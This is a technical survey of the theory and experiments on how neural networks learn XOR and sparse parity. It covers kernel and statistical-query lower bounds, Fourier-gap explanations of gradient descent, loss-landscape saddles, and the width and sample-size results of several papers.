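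For XOR, the number of possible pairs is C(n,2) = n(n - 1)/2, which is 1,225 when n = 50. A fixed kernel then needs at least 613 examples to bring the squared error below one half for every pair, although 11 bits are enough to identify the pair. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved a similar gap for two-layer ReLU networks on a version of XOR in which only two of the n directions carry the signal. Learning takes about n² examples with the neural tangent kernel, but only about n if all the weights can change and training penalises large ones. Ignoring constants, that is a million examples compared with a thousand when n = 1,000.

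The figure of n examples applies to the network that minimises the penalised error, which gradient descent may not find at a practical width. Telgarsky (2022), as summarised by Edelman and colleagues, analysed training itself and also needed a number of examples nearly proportional to n, but the network's width had to be exponential in n.

### Predicting from similar examples

Parity can mislead methods that rely on similarity even when the training set is missing only one input pattern. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, considers the parity of n bits, all of them relevant, and a learner that has every labeled pattern except one. Changing one bit flips the label, so patterns that differ from the missing one in an odd number of bits have the opposite label, and those that differ in an even number have the same label.

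With three bits, three patterns lie at distance 1 from the missing one, three at distance 2 and one at distance 3. If a method lets each pattern vote with a weight w(d) that does not increase with distance d, the correct label wins by

3·w(2) - 3·w(1) - w(3),

which is never positive. The method gets the answer wrong or, at best, ties.

For larger n, Gray proves the result for weights that decay exponentially, w(d) = r^d with r between 0 and 1, and for mixtures of such weights. The widely used Gaussian kernel has this exponential form. For a single r, the correct label's margin is the sum of C(n,d)·(-r)^d from d = 1 to n. By the binomial theorem this equals (1 - r)^n - 1, which is negative. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes fit their weights to the data instead of counting votes, but with a Gaussian kernel they also give the wrong sign. These methods favour smooth functions,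 and parity is the least smooth function on n bits by the kernel's measure.

Decision trees fail because each leaf covers the patterns that agree on certain bits. A leaf that covers more than one pattern has equal numbers of the two labels, so leaving one pattern out of training gives its label one fewer example than the other, and the tree predicts the wrong label. If the missing pattern has a leaf to itself, the tree has no examples there and predicts the majority label of the whole training set, which is also wrong because the correct label again has one fewer example. A random forest, which combines many trees, makes the same error.

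The claim about arbitrary non-increasing weights does not extend beyond three bits. With four bits, the missing pattern has four neighbours at distance 1 and six at distance 2, so a majority vote among the ten nearest is correct. A single nearest neighbour is wrong for every n when every input is relevant. In (n,k)-parity, most inputs are irrelevant, and changing one of those does not change the label. With n = 50 and k = 3, 47 of the 50 closest patterns have the correct label. Predicting from similar patterns would therefore work well if the learner had nearly all of the 10^15 patterns. It fails on any realistic sample because the available examples are too far away, so the counting bound for kernels describes the difficulty better than Gray's theorem does.

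Gray used the three-bit case to test whether a small transformer could do better. The model had to predict successive states of a row of cells, in which each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. Gray excluded the model's errors on one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from training. The transformer still learned the correct output for that pattern in 8 of 80 runs, each with 50 passes through the data. On patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded, each with 220 passes. Random forests with the same inputs and supervision were right on at most 0.4 percent of the excluded cases.

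The transformer had indirect evidence about the missing entry, because a wrong value corrupts later states, on which it did receive feedback. Gray's equation solver confirms that two successive steps determine the entry. A single step contains no information about it. No method can deduce the eighth row of a truth table from the other seven without a further assumption, and the assumption that similar inputs have similar labels is wrong for XOR.

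### What a noisy gradient reveals

Training the hidden layer removes the restriction to features chosen in advance, but gradient descent still learns about the labels only through averages, and for parity those averages are tiny. Kearns introduced the statistical query model to study learners of this type. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner asks for the average of any bounded function of the input and label, and each answer can be off by as much as τ.

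If the loss is half the squared difference between the output h(x) and the label y, the gradient for one weight is the average of h(x)·g(x) minus the average of y·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second average depends on the labels. Since y is the parity of the relevant set S, that average is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S).

Orthogonality also limits gradients. If g never exceeds 1 in size, its squared coefficients add up to at most 1 over all candidate sets. With n = 50 and k = 3, the typical coefficient is then no larger than 1/√19,600, or 1/140. Averaging over m examples leaves a random error of about 1/√m, so it takes roughly 19,600 examples to reduce the error to the size of such a coefficient. At most 1/τ² candidates can have a coefficient larger than τ. For every other candidate, an error within the allowed τ can cancel the labels'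 contribution, and the weight then moves exactly as it would if every label were 0.

Training for many steps can still fail to reveal the target. For a given starting point, the path that training would follow if all the labels were 0 is the same for every target. A network with P trainable weights computes P·T gradients in T steps along this path, and each can expose at most 1/τ² candidate parities. If P·T/τ² is far below C(n,k), most parities are never exposed. For any of these, the noise can keep the network on the zero-label path for all T steps, so the final weights don't depend on which of them is the target.

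Edelman and colleagues state the result as a trade-off between four resources. Let δ be the required probability of success over the random starting weights. If

P·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ C(n,k)/2,

then there is an (n,k)-parity for which, with probability at least 1 - δ, the first T steps are statistically independent of the target. A learner can succeed only with a large network, many steps, precise gradients or good luck. Precision is a matter of data, because about 1/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, give a gradient accurate to within τ.

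The bound is too weak to matter on small problems. A network with 64 hidden units and 50 inputs has 3,329 trainable parameters, so for k = 3 three steps are enough to exceed C(n,k)/2 = 9,800, even with the crudest gradients. If a small network fails to learn three-input parity, the failure therefore needs another explanation, such as too few examples or poor training settings. The bound becomes much stronger as n and k grow. With n = 1,000, k = 10, the same 64 units, a precision of 0.01 and a required success rate of one half, the noise can keep training from learning anything for about 10^14 steps.

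### Ways past the bound

Exhaustive search meets the bound by making a single resource large enough on its own. The learner estimates the correlation between each candidate subset's parity and the labels, which is 1 for the right subset and 0 for every other. Rough estimates are enough, so a number of examples logarithmic in n suffices, but there are about n^k subsets to test. The learner can test them one after another, which takes time, or in parallel, which takes a larger model. It can also test a random tenth of them and succeed one time in ten. As Edelman and colleagues note, the bound also permits mixtures, such as a network of size n^(k/2) trained on n^(k/2) examples. A fixed kernel does not allow such trades, because adding units or steps does not reduce the n^k examples it needs.

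Training the hidden layer well therefore reduces the number of examples needed, and the cases where ordinary gradient descent learns parity are consistent with the bound. For constant k, n^k is polynomial in n. When k grows with n, the bound rules out learning with only polynomial amounts of weights, steps and precision.

The theorem assumes that the error in each gradient takes whatever value within τ hides the target best. Real training need not satisfy this assumption, because the error from sampling a batch of examples is random rather than chosen to hide the target. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Abbe and colleagues extended the limits on statistical queries to training on small batches, but only when the gradients are imprecise enough for the batch size.

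The limit does not hold outside those conditions. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that exact gradients on small batches can do far more than statistical queries can. With a batch of one, the gradient comes from a single example instead of a population average, so it can carry the exact bits of that example and its label into the weights. A network built for the purpose can store these examples and run any efficient learning algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination. The construction gives no reason to expect a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights to perform elimination, because such a network has no mechanism for storing equations and adding them.

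Changing the inputs is another way out, because the orthogonality behind both lower bounds depends on uniform, independent inputs.

### Hard to train without bad local minima

The statistical query argument counts candidates and does not describe the obstacles gradient descent meets. Poor local minima, points where every small change increases the loss although much better solutions exist elsewhere, do not explain the difficulty in general. The tree-shaped model in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* has none among its minimum-norm solutions, although the statistical query bound applies to it. Even without the norm condition, every non-optimal point has a continuous path to a strictly lower loss along which the loss never increases.

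The paper attributes the difficulty to saddle points, where the gradient is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss falls in at least one direction. How quickly a learner can leave a saddle depends on how steeply the loss falls. A small move of size t lowers the loss by about t² at an ordinary saddle, but by only about t^q at a saddle of order q.

A toy model with one weight per input shows how parity produces very flat saddles. Let the output be w1·w2·…·wn times the parity of all n inputs, so that the average loss is (1 - w1·w2·…·wn)²/2, which is zero when the product of the weights is 1. If n = 50 and every weight is 0.1, the product is 10^-50, and the gradient for each weight has a magnitude of about 10^-49. There is no barrier between this point and the solution, but the slope towards it is too small to measure from any realistic sample. Changing one weight makes a visible difference only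 when nearly all the weights are large.

For the tree model, the paper proves that parity on n inputs creates a saddle of order at least n/2 around a half-learned solution. With 50 inputs the order is at least 25, so a step of size 0.1 changes the loss by something like 10^-25. The paper also shows that at every point with zero gradient that is not a global minimum, some part of the model has less than its full rank, so the model behaves like a smaller one. To escape, the model must use the unused capacity, but for parity, learning only part of the missing interaction reduces the loss by almost nothing.

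These theorems concern the exact average loss over all inputs, and a model that multiplies its inputs together instead of passing them through ReLU units. They prove that a loss can have no bad local minima and still be very hard to minimize, but they do not prove that flat saddles are why ReLU networks struggle with parity. The paper conjectures that the results extend to other hard targets.

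## How does training the hidden layer find the relevant inputs?

The first gradient of a ReLU unit differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs, even though no single input correlates with a parity label. Only examples that activate the unit contribute to its gradient, and within that group the inputs are no longer independent. Barak and colleagues base their explanation of how gradient descent learns parity on this difference in gradients.

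### The first gradient of one unit

For a single unit with an odd number n of inputs, all weights equal to 1 and no added constant, the correlation loss is minus the label y times the unit's output. Its gradient for weight i is minus the average of y·xi over all input patterns, where xi is input i and patterns that leave the unit off count as zero.

The unit is on when more than half of its inputs are +1. We can write this as (1 + Maj(x))/2, where the majority function Maj(x) is the more common input value, +1 or -1. The product y·xi is a parity of k - 1 inputs if input i is relevant and of k + 1 inputs if it is not. Each gradient is therefore minus one half of the majority function's Fourier coefficient for the inputs in that parity. Swapping inputs does not change the majority, so this coefficient depends only on how many inputs the parity has.

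With n = 5 and y = x1·x2, we can count the cases by hand. The unit is on for 16 of the 32 patterns, those with at most two inputs equal to -1:

| Inputs equal to -1 | Patterns | Sum of y·x1 | Sum of y·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | -1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | -2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | -2 |

The product y·x1 equals x2, which is more often +1 than -1 when most of the inputs are +1. Dividing the totals by 32 and changing the sign gives a gradient of -3/16 for x1 and, by symmetry, x2, and +1/16 for each of the three irrelevant inputs. These gradients are the majority function's coefficients for five inputs, 3/8 at order 1 and -1/8 at order 3, halved and with the sign changed. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 raises the two relevant weights to 19/16 and lowers the others to 15/16.

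Barak and colleagues use the term "Fourier gap" for the difference in size between the coefficients of order k - 1 and order k + 1. In the example, the gradients have sizes 3/16 and 1/16, so they differ by 1/8. Knowing every gradient to within half that difference is enough to identify the relevant inputs, because they are the k inputs with the largest gradients.

When most inputs are relevant, the gap can reverse, so that irrelevant inputs have the larger coefficient. With n = 5 and k = 4, the relevant inputs have the order-3 coefficient, of size 1/8, and the single irrelevant input has the order-5 coefficient, of size 3/8. Barak and colleagues therefore prove their bound for n ≥ 4k.

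If k is odd, this unit's average gradient is zero at every input, because all even-order coefficients of the majority function are zero. Adding a constant to the unit's sum restores the signal. With seven inputs and k = 3, a constant of -2 turns the unit on only when at most two inputs are -1, and the gradients become -5/128 at the relevant inputs and +3/128 at the others. Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks failed on odd k without such constants.

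### How many examples reveal the gap?

For the majority function, the coefficient of order k - 1 is (n - k)/(k - 1) times as large as the one of order k + 1. With many inputs, the irrelevant gradients are therefore tiny compared with the relevant ones. But the relevant gradients are small too. The majority function has equal coefficients on all C(n,k-1) sets of size k - 1, so none can exceed 1/√C(n,k-1), which shrinks as n^(-(k-1)/2) for fixed k. Barak and colleagues prove that the gap between the two coefficients for even k is at least 0.03·(n - 1)^(-(k-1)/2), so it shrinks no faster than this rate.

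With n = 51, the majority coefficients are 0.112 at order 1, 0.0023 at order 3 and 0.00015 at order 5. The gap is about 0.110 for k = 2 (order 1 minus order 3) and 0.0021 for k = 4 (order 3 minus order 5). Ignoring constants and a factor of log n, reducing the sampling error to the size of the gap takes about 1/gap² examples, which is 83 for k = 2 and 217,000 for k = 4. In general, detecting the gap takes about n^(k-1) examples. For smooth units, Singh and colleagues proved a bound on effective width times the number of examples that has the same power of n.

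Wrong labels do little harm to this method. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, the pattern of averages stays the same but each average shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples. Gaussian elimination fails at much lower noise rates.

### From the first step to a working network

A single unit cannot represent parity, so finding the relevant inputs is only part of the task. Barak and colleagues prove that a full two-layer ReLU network can learn parity for even k, using a modified training procedure:

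- Every hidden unit starts with random input weights of +1 and -1. This changes the signs of the Fourier coefficients but not their sizes. The units come in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the network's output starts at zero.
- The first step uses a very large batch. Weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is so strong in this step that it erases the starting weights. Each hidden unit keeps only a multiple of its gradient, with weights of size about 1/(2k) on the relevant inputs and much smaller weights elsewhere.
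- The hidden layer then stays fixed, and training changes only the output weights. This is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

The output weights can produce parity only if the hidden layer contains suitable units. The proof requires k units that add up the relevant inputs with equal weights and have evenly spaced constants, because each such unit can add one bend to parity's zigzag. A unit can be one of these only if its k relevant weights started with the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1-k). A hidden layer of width about k·2^k, up to a logarithmic factor, is likely to contain all k units, and this width does not depend on n.

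The batch has about n^k examples, n times as many as the gap alone requires. The extra examples reduce the small random error in every irrelevant weight. In the unit's weighted sum, n such errors add up to about √n times a single one, so each must be smaller by a factor of √n.

### Other starting weights

Weights of +1 and -1 simplify the proof, but most practitioners draw starting weights from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. Barak and colleagues computed exact gaps for such weights with n = 15 and found that a sizable fraction of random units had gaps comparable to the majority function's. They left a proof for these weights as an open problem because it requires lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of random threshold functions, about which little is known.

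*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* instead gives an upper bound for Gaussian weights. The average squared coefficient on a set of q inputs is less than 6·e^(-q/4), where the coefficient is computed for the function that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The proof writes the square as an average over two independent input patterns, x and x'. The probability that a random unit is on for both depends only on their overlap, x·x'/n. If we expand this probability in powers of the overlap, every power below q averages to zero because none of its terms contains all q inputs. The higher powers remain, but they are small.

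For small sets among many inputs, the first remaining power dominates. It gives an average squared coefficient of about 1/(2πn) at order 1 and 1/(2πn³) at order 3, the same as for the majority function. Gaussian weights therefore do little worse than the majority function when k is small, at least on average, but far worse when k is large. When all n inputs are relevant, majority coefficients can be as large as about 1/√n, while those of a typical Gaussian unit are exponentially small.

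By the paper's theorem, noisy gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization needs a number of steps exponential in k to make any real progress. This holds for every parity, including the one on all inputs, whereas the statistical query bound only guarantees that some parity is hard. The theorem assumes the correlation loss and Gaussian noise added to every weight at each step. It also applies only to large k. With 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units, 1,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it requires k above 1,600, so it doesn't explain a failure at k = 5.

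### Why the error stays flat

With small batches, it takes many steps to distinguish the relevant inputs. Each weight follows a random walk, and the relevant weights also drift slightly in a consistent direction. Suppose the drift per step is β and each batch has B examples. After t steps, the drift has moved a relevant weight by tβ, while noise has moved every weight by about √(t/B). The drift exceeds the noise once the total number of examples, t·B, is greater than 1/β², which is again about n^(k-1).

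Before that point, the error shows almost no progress. Barak and colleagues plotted individual weights during training and found that the loss started to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew throughout the plateau, faster than random noise alone would explain.

The plateau is easy to calculate in a simplified network. Barak and colleagues divide the inputs into k equal blocks with one relevant input in each, compute a weighted sum of each block, and multiply the k sums together. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. For each relevant weight, the average gradient is minus the product of the other k - 1 relevant weights, so each relevant weight grows faster as the others grow.

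The error depends on the probability p that each relevant weight outweighs the irrelevant part of its block. When it does not, the sign of that block's sum is unrelated to its relevant input, so the whole product predicts no better than chance. If all k blocks have the same p, the error is (1 - p^k)/2. When p is small, p^k is far smaller, so even a large improvement in p barely changes the error.

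Suppose that k = 3, each block has 100 inputs, the relevant weights start at 1 and the irrelevant ones start at +1 or -1. With exact gradients and very small steps, each relevant weight v grows at the rate v², so v = 1/(1 - t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The 99 irrelevant terms in a block add up to an odd number, which is +1 or -1 with probability 0.16. Therefore, until v reaches 3 at t = 2/3, p is 0.16 and the error is 49.8 percent. By t = 0.95, v has reached 20 and the error is about 6 percent.

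The plateau takes up more of training as k increases. With k = 4 and the same block size, the error stays above 49 percent for 96 percent of training. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the error is below 49 percent for a share of training that is at most on the order of (n/k)^(1-k/2). They also prove that the network learns in about (n/k)^(2k-1) steps with batches of any size, even a single example.

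This network multiplies k sums together, which gives it the right interaction order from the start, so its exact timings do not carry over to ReLU networks. Some networks also learn parity without a plateau. When Barak and colleagues trained wide networks whose units raise their weighted sum to the power k, the error fell steadily from the beginning.

### Evidence against random search

A long plateau followed by a sudden fall in error could also mean that training searches at random until it finds the solution. Barak and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

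Barak and colleagues used the distribution of training times to test whether training finds the relevant inputs by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate sets, so about 51 of a million random searches would succeed on the first guess. In a million training runs, they saw none that finished much sooner than usual.

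They also restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples. Training times were similar across runs that shared initial weights but varied considerably between runs that didn't. If training were a random search driven by batch noise, new examples would have changed the training time as much as new weights did. The Fourier gap explains the result, because the initial weights determine the size of the first gradients.

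Experiments with wider networks also suggest that hidden units don't search independently for the relevant inputs. If they did, a network with a thousand times as many units would find them about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tried up to three million units for k = 3 and n from 30 to 50, but training times levelled off as width increased. Adding units mainly reduced the number of unusually slow runs.

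These results rule out a search without memory, but they do not prove that the gap in the first gradient controls the entire process, because the gradients change as the weights move. For a unit with a sine activation, Barak and colleagues found that the gap grew during training, which their theorem does not explain.

### Two phases for XOR

For XOR, the theory can follow the weights throughout training. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024) analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers train at the same time, using ordinary gradient steps on batches of fresh examples and the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification. Each hidden unit starts with input weights w in a random direction and an output weight a with a random sign and a magnitude equal to ‖w‖, the norm of w.

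In the first phase the network's output is close to zero, so the gradient of the logistic loss depends on the label but hardly at all on the output. Each unit therefore develops almost independently of the others. With y = x1·x2, the gradient for w1 depends on the average of x2 over the examples that switch the unit on, counting the others as zero. When no single weight dominates, this average is about w2/(‖w‖·√(2π)). Multiplying by a cancels ‖w‖, so if a is positive,

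- w1 grows at the rate 0.4·w2, and
- w2 grows at the rate 0.4·w1.

If a unit's output weight a is positive, the sum of its input weights, w1 + w2, grows exponentially while the difference, w1 - w2, shrinks, so the unit turns towards (1, 1) or (-1, -1), where the label is +1. If a is negative, the difference grows and the sum shrinks, so the unit turns towards (1, -1) or (-1, 1), where the label is -1. The average of x2 is again a Fourier coefficient of order k - 1 = 1, and it increases as w2 takes up more of the unit's total weight, which explains how the gap can grow during training for XOR.

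At the start, the relevant part of w is about 1/√n of the whole. Growing by a factor of √n at a rate of 0.4 takes a time of about 1.25·ln n, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For n = 1,000 and a step size of 0.1, that is roughly 87 steps. The estimate is rough because the approximation fails once the relevant part becomes comparable in size to the rest.

The network's output is not exactly zero, and a simple bound on the resulting error is far larger than the signal. Glasgow avoids this problem by pairing each example with a copy in which both relevant inputs have the opposite sign, which leaves the label unchanged. The two examples' contributions to the gradients of a unit's relevant weights nearly cancel unless the sign change switches the unit on or off. All of the signal and most of the error come from the rare pairs that do switch the unit, so the error is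 small enough relative to the signal for a substantial fraction of the units. By the end of this phase, each of the four useful directions has at least a tenth of all units pointing mainly along it.

The second phase amplifies these units. A unit's input weights grow in proportion to its output weight, and its output weight grows in proportion to its response to the examples. Each speeds up the other, so the units that have found the features grow exponentially. The remaining units grow no faster than the weakest of the four groups, so their share of the network stays small. If the output weights were fixed at equal sizes, the useful units would grow only linearly. The other units could then grow at a similar rate and eventually make up a significant part of the network, and Glasgow's proof would no longer work.

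The logistic loss also balances the four groups. Examples that the network classifies with less confidence produce larger gradients, so the group with the weakest output grows fastest. Eventually the network classifies all four combinations of the relevant inputs correctly by a wide margin.

Each batch contains slightly more than n examples, and the number of steps grows only as a power of log n. Training therefore uses n examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n² for a fixed kernel. No method that works equally well when the input space is rotated can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

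Glasgow's summary describes the network's width as polynomial, while *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a power of log n. Both are correct because Glasgow's proof requires a width of at least (log n)^C and allows any width up to n^C, for some constant C.

Glasgow's proof requires fresh batches of more than n examples, and extending it to batches of one is an open question. Repeated training on a fixed dataset would need a different argument, because the gradient on the dataset is close to the true average for all possible weights only with about n² examples. The second phase also relies on Boolean inputs, and Glasgow knows of no direct way to extend it to Gaussian ones.

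The theorem also applies only to very large n. According to Kou and colleagues, reaching an error of ε requires n to be at least e^((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. Even if C were 1, an error of 5 percent would require about 485 million inputs. The proof shows how the number of examples needed grows with n, but not how many a network with 50 inputs will need.

### What has been proved

Several earlier results needed either more examples or much wider networks than Glasgow's. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, train only the hidden layer, and each unit's weights barely change. The required width is polylogarithmic in the number of examples and the target error, but it also depends on how well the network's initial features separate the labels. For XOR, this makes the width grow as n^8, which is 39 trillion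 units for n = 50, ignoring constants.

*Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) reduces the width to n², or 2,500 units. Both layers are trained, using one new example per step, which is closer to ordinary practice than most of the other proofs. The weights can move much further than in the earlier analysis. But the number of examples still grows as n², a rate that a fixed kernel can match.

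In a second theorem from the same paper, the network needs only about n examples, but its hidden units can only grow or shrink, not change direction. It has about n^n units, so some already point in useful directions by chance, and training makes those dominate. Telgarsky calls this feature selection. In two illustrative runs on XOR with 20 inputs and 64 examples, the hidden units rotated less and grew more unevenly in a network with 256 units than in one with 16.

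Among methods that take a practical number of steps, the one by Kou and colleagues has the lowest proved example requirement for general k. Its hidden units output the k-th power of the weighted sum instead of a ReLU. The average gradient at an irrelevant input is then exactly zero, because its formula combines a parity of k + 1 inputs with a (k - 1)-th power, whose terms each contain at most k - 1 inputs. At a relevant input, the gradient is proportional to the product of the unit's other k - 1 relevant weights. This signal does not shrink with n, but the random variation in the gradient from a single example grows as n^((k-1)/2), so the learner again needs about n^(k-1) examples.

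The weights start at +1 or -1, and the output weights never change. Training replaces each gradient with its sign, or with zero if its magnitude is below a threshold. In units whose output weight has the right sign, the weights on relevant inputs then all move by the same amount, while weight decay shrinks the weights on irrelevant inputs. The biggest departure from ordinary training is the activation function, the k-th power, because choosing it requires knowing the interaction order k in advance.

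Edelman and colleagues proved a trade-off between a network's width and the number of examples it needs. Each unit in their network starts with nonzero weights on only s of the n inputs, so its gradients behave roughly like those of a majority over s inputs, with a gap of about s^(-(k-1)/2). But the unit is useful only if those s inputs include all k relevant ones. This happens with probability of about (s/n)^k, so the network needs about (n/s)^k units. For k = 4 and n = 1,000, reducing s from 1,000 to 100 cuts the number of examples about a thousandfold but requires about 10,000 times as many units.

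The table compares the results for uniform, independent +1/-1 inputs. Here ε is the target error, and the entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Result | k | Training method | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | 2 | SGD on the hidden layer, which barely moves | n^8 | n²/ε |
| Telgarsky | 2 | SGD on both layers, one example per step | n² | n²/ε |
| Telgarsky | 2 | Continuous-time training, units cannot turn | n^n | n/ε |
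| Glasgow | 2 | SGD on both layers, large fresh batches | (log n)^C to n^C | n |
| Barak and colleagues | Even | One large step on the hidden layer, then output weights only | k·2^k | n^(k+2)/ε² |
| Edelman and colleagues | General | SGD from sparse starting weights | (n/s)^k | (s/k)^(k-1)·n²/ε² |
| Kou and colleagues | General | Signs of gradients, k-th power activation, fixed output weights | 2^O(k) | n^(k-1) |

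Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step. The figure for Barak and colleagues differs from the n^(k+1)/ε² in Kou and colleagues' comparison. The main text of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* gives a number of steps proportional to n, but the full theorem in the appendix has n², and the proof supports the appendix. Telgarsky's comparison uses the larger number. Most of these examples are used to train the output weights, because every step in the theorem uses a new batch of n^k examples, even after the hidden layer has stopped changing.

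Recent work has extended the theory to training on a fixed dataset. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) bounds the test loss on a rotated version of XOR by about n³/m, using smooth activations and a width of n^6. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) improves the rate to n²/m for ReLU networks. In its experiments, two-layer networks of 128 units had an error of about 0.15·n²/m. One experiment used only six inputs, which allow 64 patterns, so it is a weak test of how the error scales to many inputs. The rate is also no better than a kernel's, because the analysis assumes that the network's initial features already separate the labels.

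For general k, n^(k-1) was still the standard figure in June 2025, when *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* cited it for the sign-gradient method. It also mentions a conjecture that the optimal number of examples is about n^(k/2) for k of at least 2. Glasgow attributes a different conjecture, n^(k-1), to work by Abbe and colleagues on gradient descent. The two conjectures agree for XOR, but for k = 4 and n = 100 they give 10,000 and a million examples respectively.

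Kou and colleagues report that Abbe and colleagues proved lower bounds for learners that use only correlations with the labels. The bounds are n^(k-1) for Boolean inputs and n^(k/2) for Gaussian inputs. A method that learned parity on Boolean inputs from n^(k/2) examples would therefore have to use more than these correlations. None of the theorems in the table covers the setup that experimenters try most often, which is training both layers of a ReLU network together on small batches, from random Gaussian or uniform starting weights, with k = 3 or more.

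## How many examples and hidden units do experiments need?

Two hidden units can represent XOR, but a network with only two often stalls in training at 75 percent accuracy, with one of the four input patterns wrong. Adding a third unit usually prevents this.

### Why the smallest networks stall

In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. They used search methods that chemists use to find stable arrangements of atoms, and compiled nearly complete lists of the local minima for networks with one to six hidden units. The networks had tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and the loss included a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights.

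When the weight penalty λ is one millionth, the two-unit network has some minima that fail to fit the four patterns. With three or more units, every minimum fits them except the point where all the weights are zero. That point is a minimum for every network size and every λ tested, because no single input correlates with the label, so small weights add more to the penalty than they take off the error. Penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 leave fewer minima, but at least one still fails to fit the patterns.

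Mehta and colleagues found that switching off the surplus units in a larger network to leave the two-unit solution gives a saddle point, which has one downhill direction for each unused unit. The smallest solution that is a minimum in a larger network uses three units. With six units and λ = 0.01, one minimum had three units connected and the other three switched off.

In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) studied ReLU networks with no bias terms and with output weights fixed, half at +1 and half at -1. Such a network needs at least four hidden units to compute XOR, and they proved that training a four-unit network from small random weights fails at least 75 percent of the time.

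A network with four hidden units can fail to learn XOR because of its starting weights. Of the two units with output weight +1, one must respond to (1, 1) and the other to (-1, -1). Each starts out responding to exactly one of these patterns, with equal probability. Training cannot change which one, because every example that activates the unit either strengthens that response or moves the weights at right angles to that pattern. The two units therefore cover both patterns half the time. The same is true of the two units with output weight -1, so all four patterns are covered only a quarter of the time. The network misclassifies any pattern that isn't covered, which limits its accuracy to 75 percent.

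The same calculation gives larger networks of this type a 56 percent chance of full coverage with six units, 88 percent with ten and 99.6 percent with 20. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that training with more than 32 units succeeds with a probability of at least 99.7 percent.

### Fewer examples with more units

When the training set contains all four XOR patterns, an experiment cannot show whether a larger network also generalises better. Brutzkus and Globerson therefore used a longer input made of many pairs of +1/-1 values. The label is +1 if the two values match in at least one pair, and -1 otherwise. Each hidden unit applies the same two weights to every pair and outputs its largest response. Four hidden units can represent this rule too.

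If every positive training example contains all four patterns and every negative one contains both mixed patterns, a network can fit the data by detecting (1, 1) alone. It will then misclassify a new example whose only matching pair is (-1, -1). A four-unit network makes this kind of mistake with probability at least 69 percent, even though it fits the training data perfectly. With at least 240 units, training almost always finds the full rule.

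The four-unit network needs an example that exposes its mistake, and such examples may be rare. If 98 percent of the examples with each label contain every pattern that label allows, the 240-unit network needs at most two examples to bring its error below 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, while the four-unit network needs at least 129. If the share is 70 percent or less, the theorem does not guarantee any difference between the two networks.

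The result shows that extra units can reduce the number of examples needed in a setting where the search is easy. The network's design already specifies which inputs belong together, so training only has to cover four directions. In (n,k)-parity, the network must also find the k relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones.

### Continuous inputs and restarts

Guo and Barbu trained two-layer ReLU networks on the continuous version of parity, in which the label is the sign of a product of k inputs. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

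Their choice of 4, 64, 128 and 128 hidden units for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5 came from an experiment with 1,000 training examples and no irrelevant inputs. At each width they trained from ten random starts and kept the network with the lowest training loss. They then picked the width with the best test AUC. The chosen widths therefore apply to approximating the function when the relevant inputs are already known, and they are not minimum requirements. *A Study of Feature Interactions and Pruning on Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation by Guo (2020), reports test AUCs close to 1 with 20 units for k = 3 and 100 for k = 4, given enough examples. For k = 5 the network had 500.

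Irrelevant inputs made the task much harder. With 15 inputs in total, the test AUC rose with the number of examples but never reached that of a network given only the relevant inputs. At some widths, the training loss was highest at an intermediate number of examples (1,000 for k = 4 and 3,000 for k = 5), probably because the network could not easily memorise that many examples but needed more to learn the rule.

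Guo measured how many inputs the networks could handle, using 512 hidden units and keeping whichever of ten starts had the lowest training loss. With 3,000 examples, the networks worked for up to about 50 inputs when k = 3, 35 when k = 4 and 20 when k = 5. Above these limits, the test AUC dropped quickly from near 1 to 0.5. If learning took exactly n^(k-1) examples, the estimate based on the size of the first gradient, the limits would be about 55, 14 and 7. This estimate ignores constants, so the close match for k = 3 may be luck, but the measured limits fall more slowly than the estimated ones as k increases.

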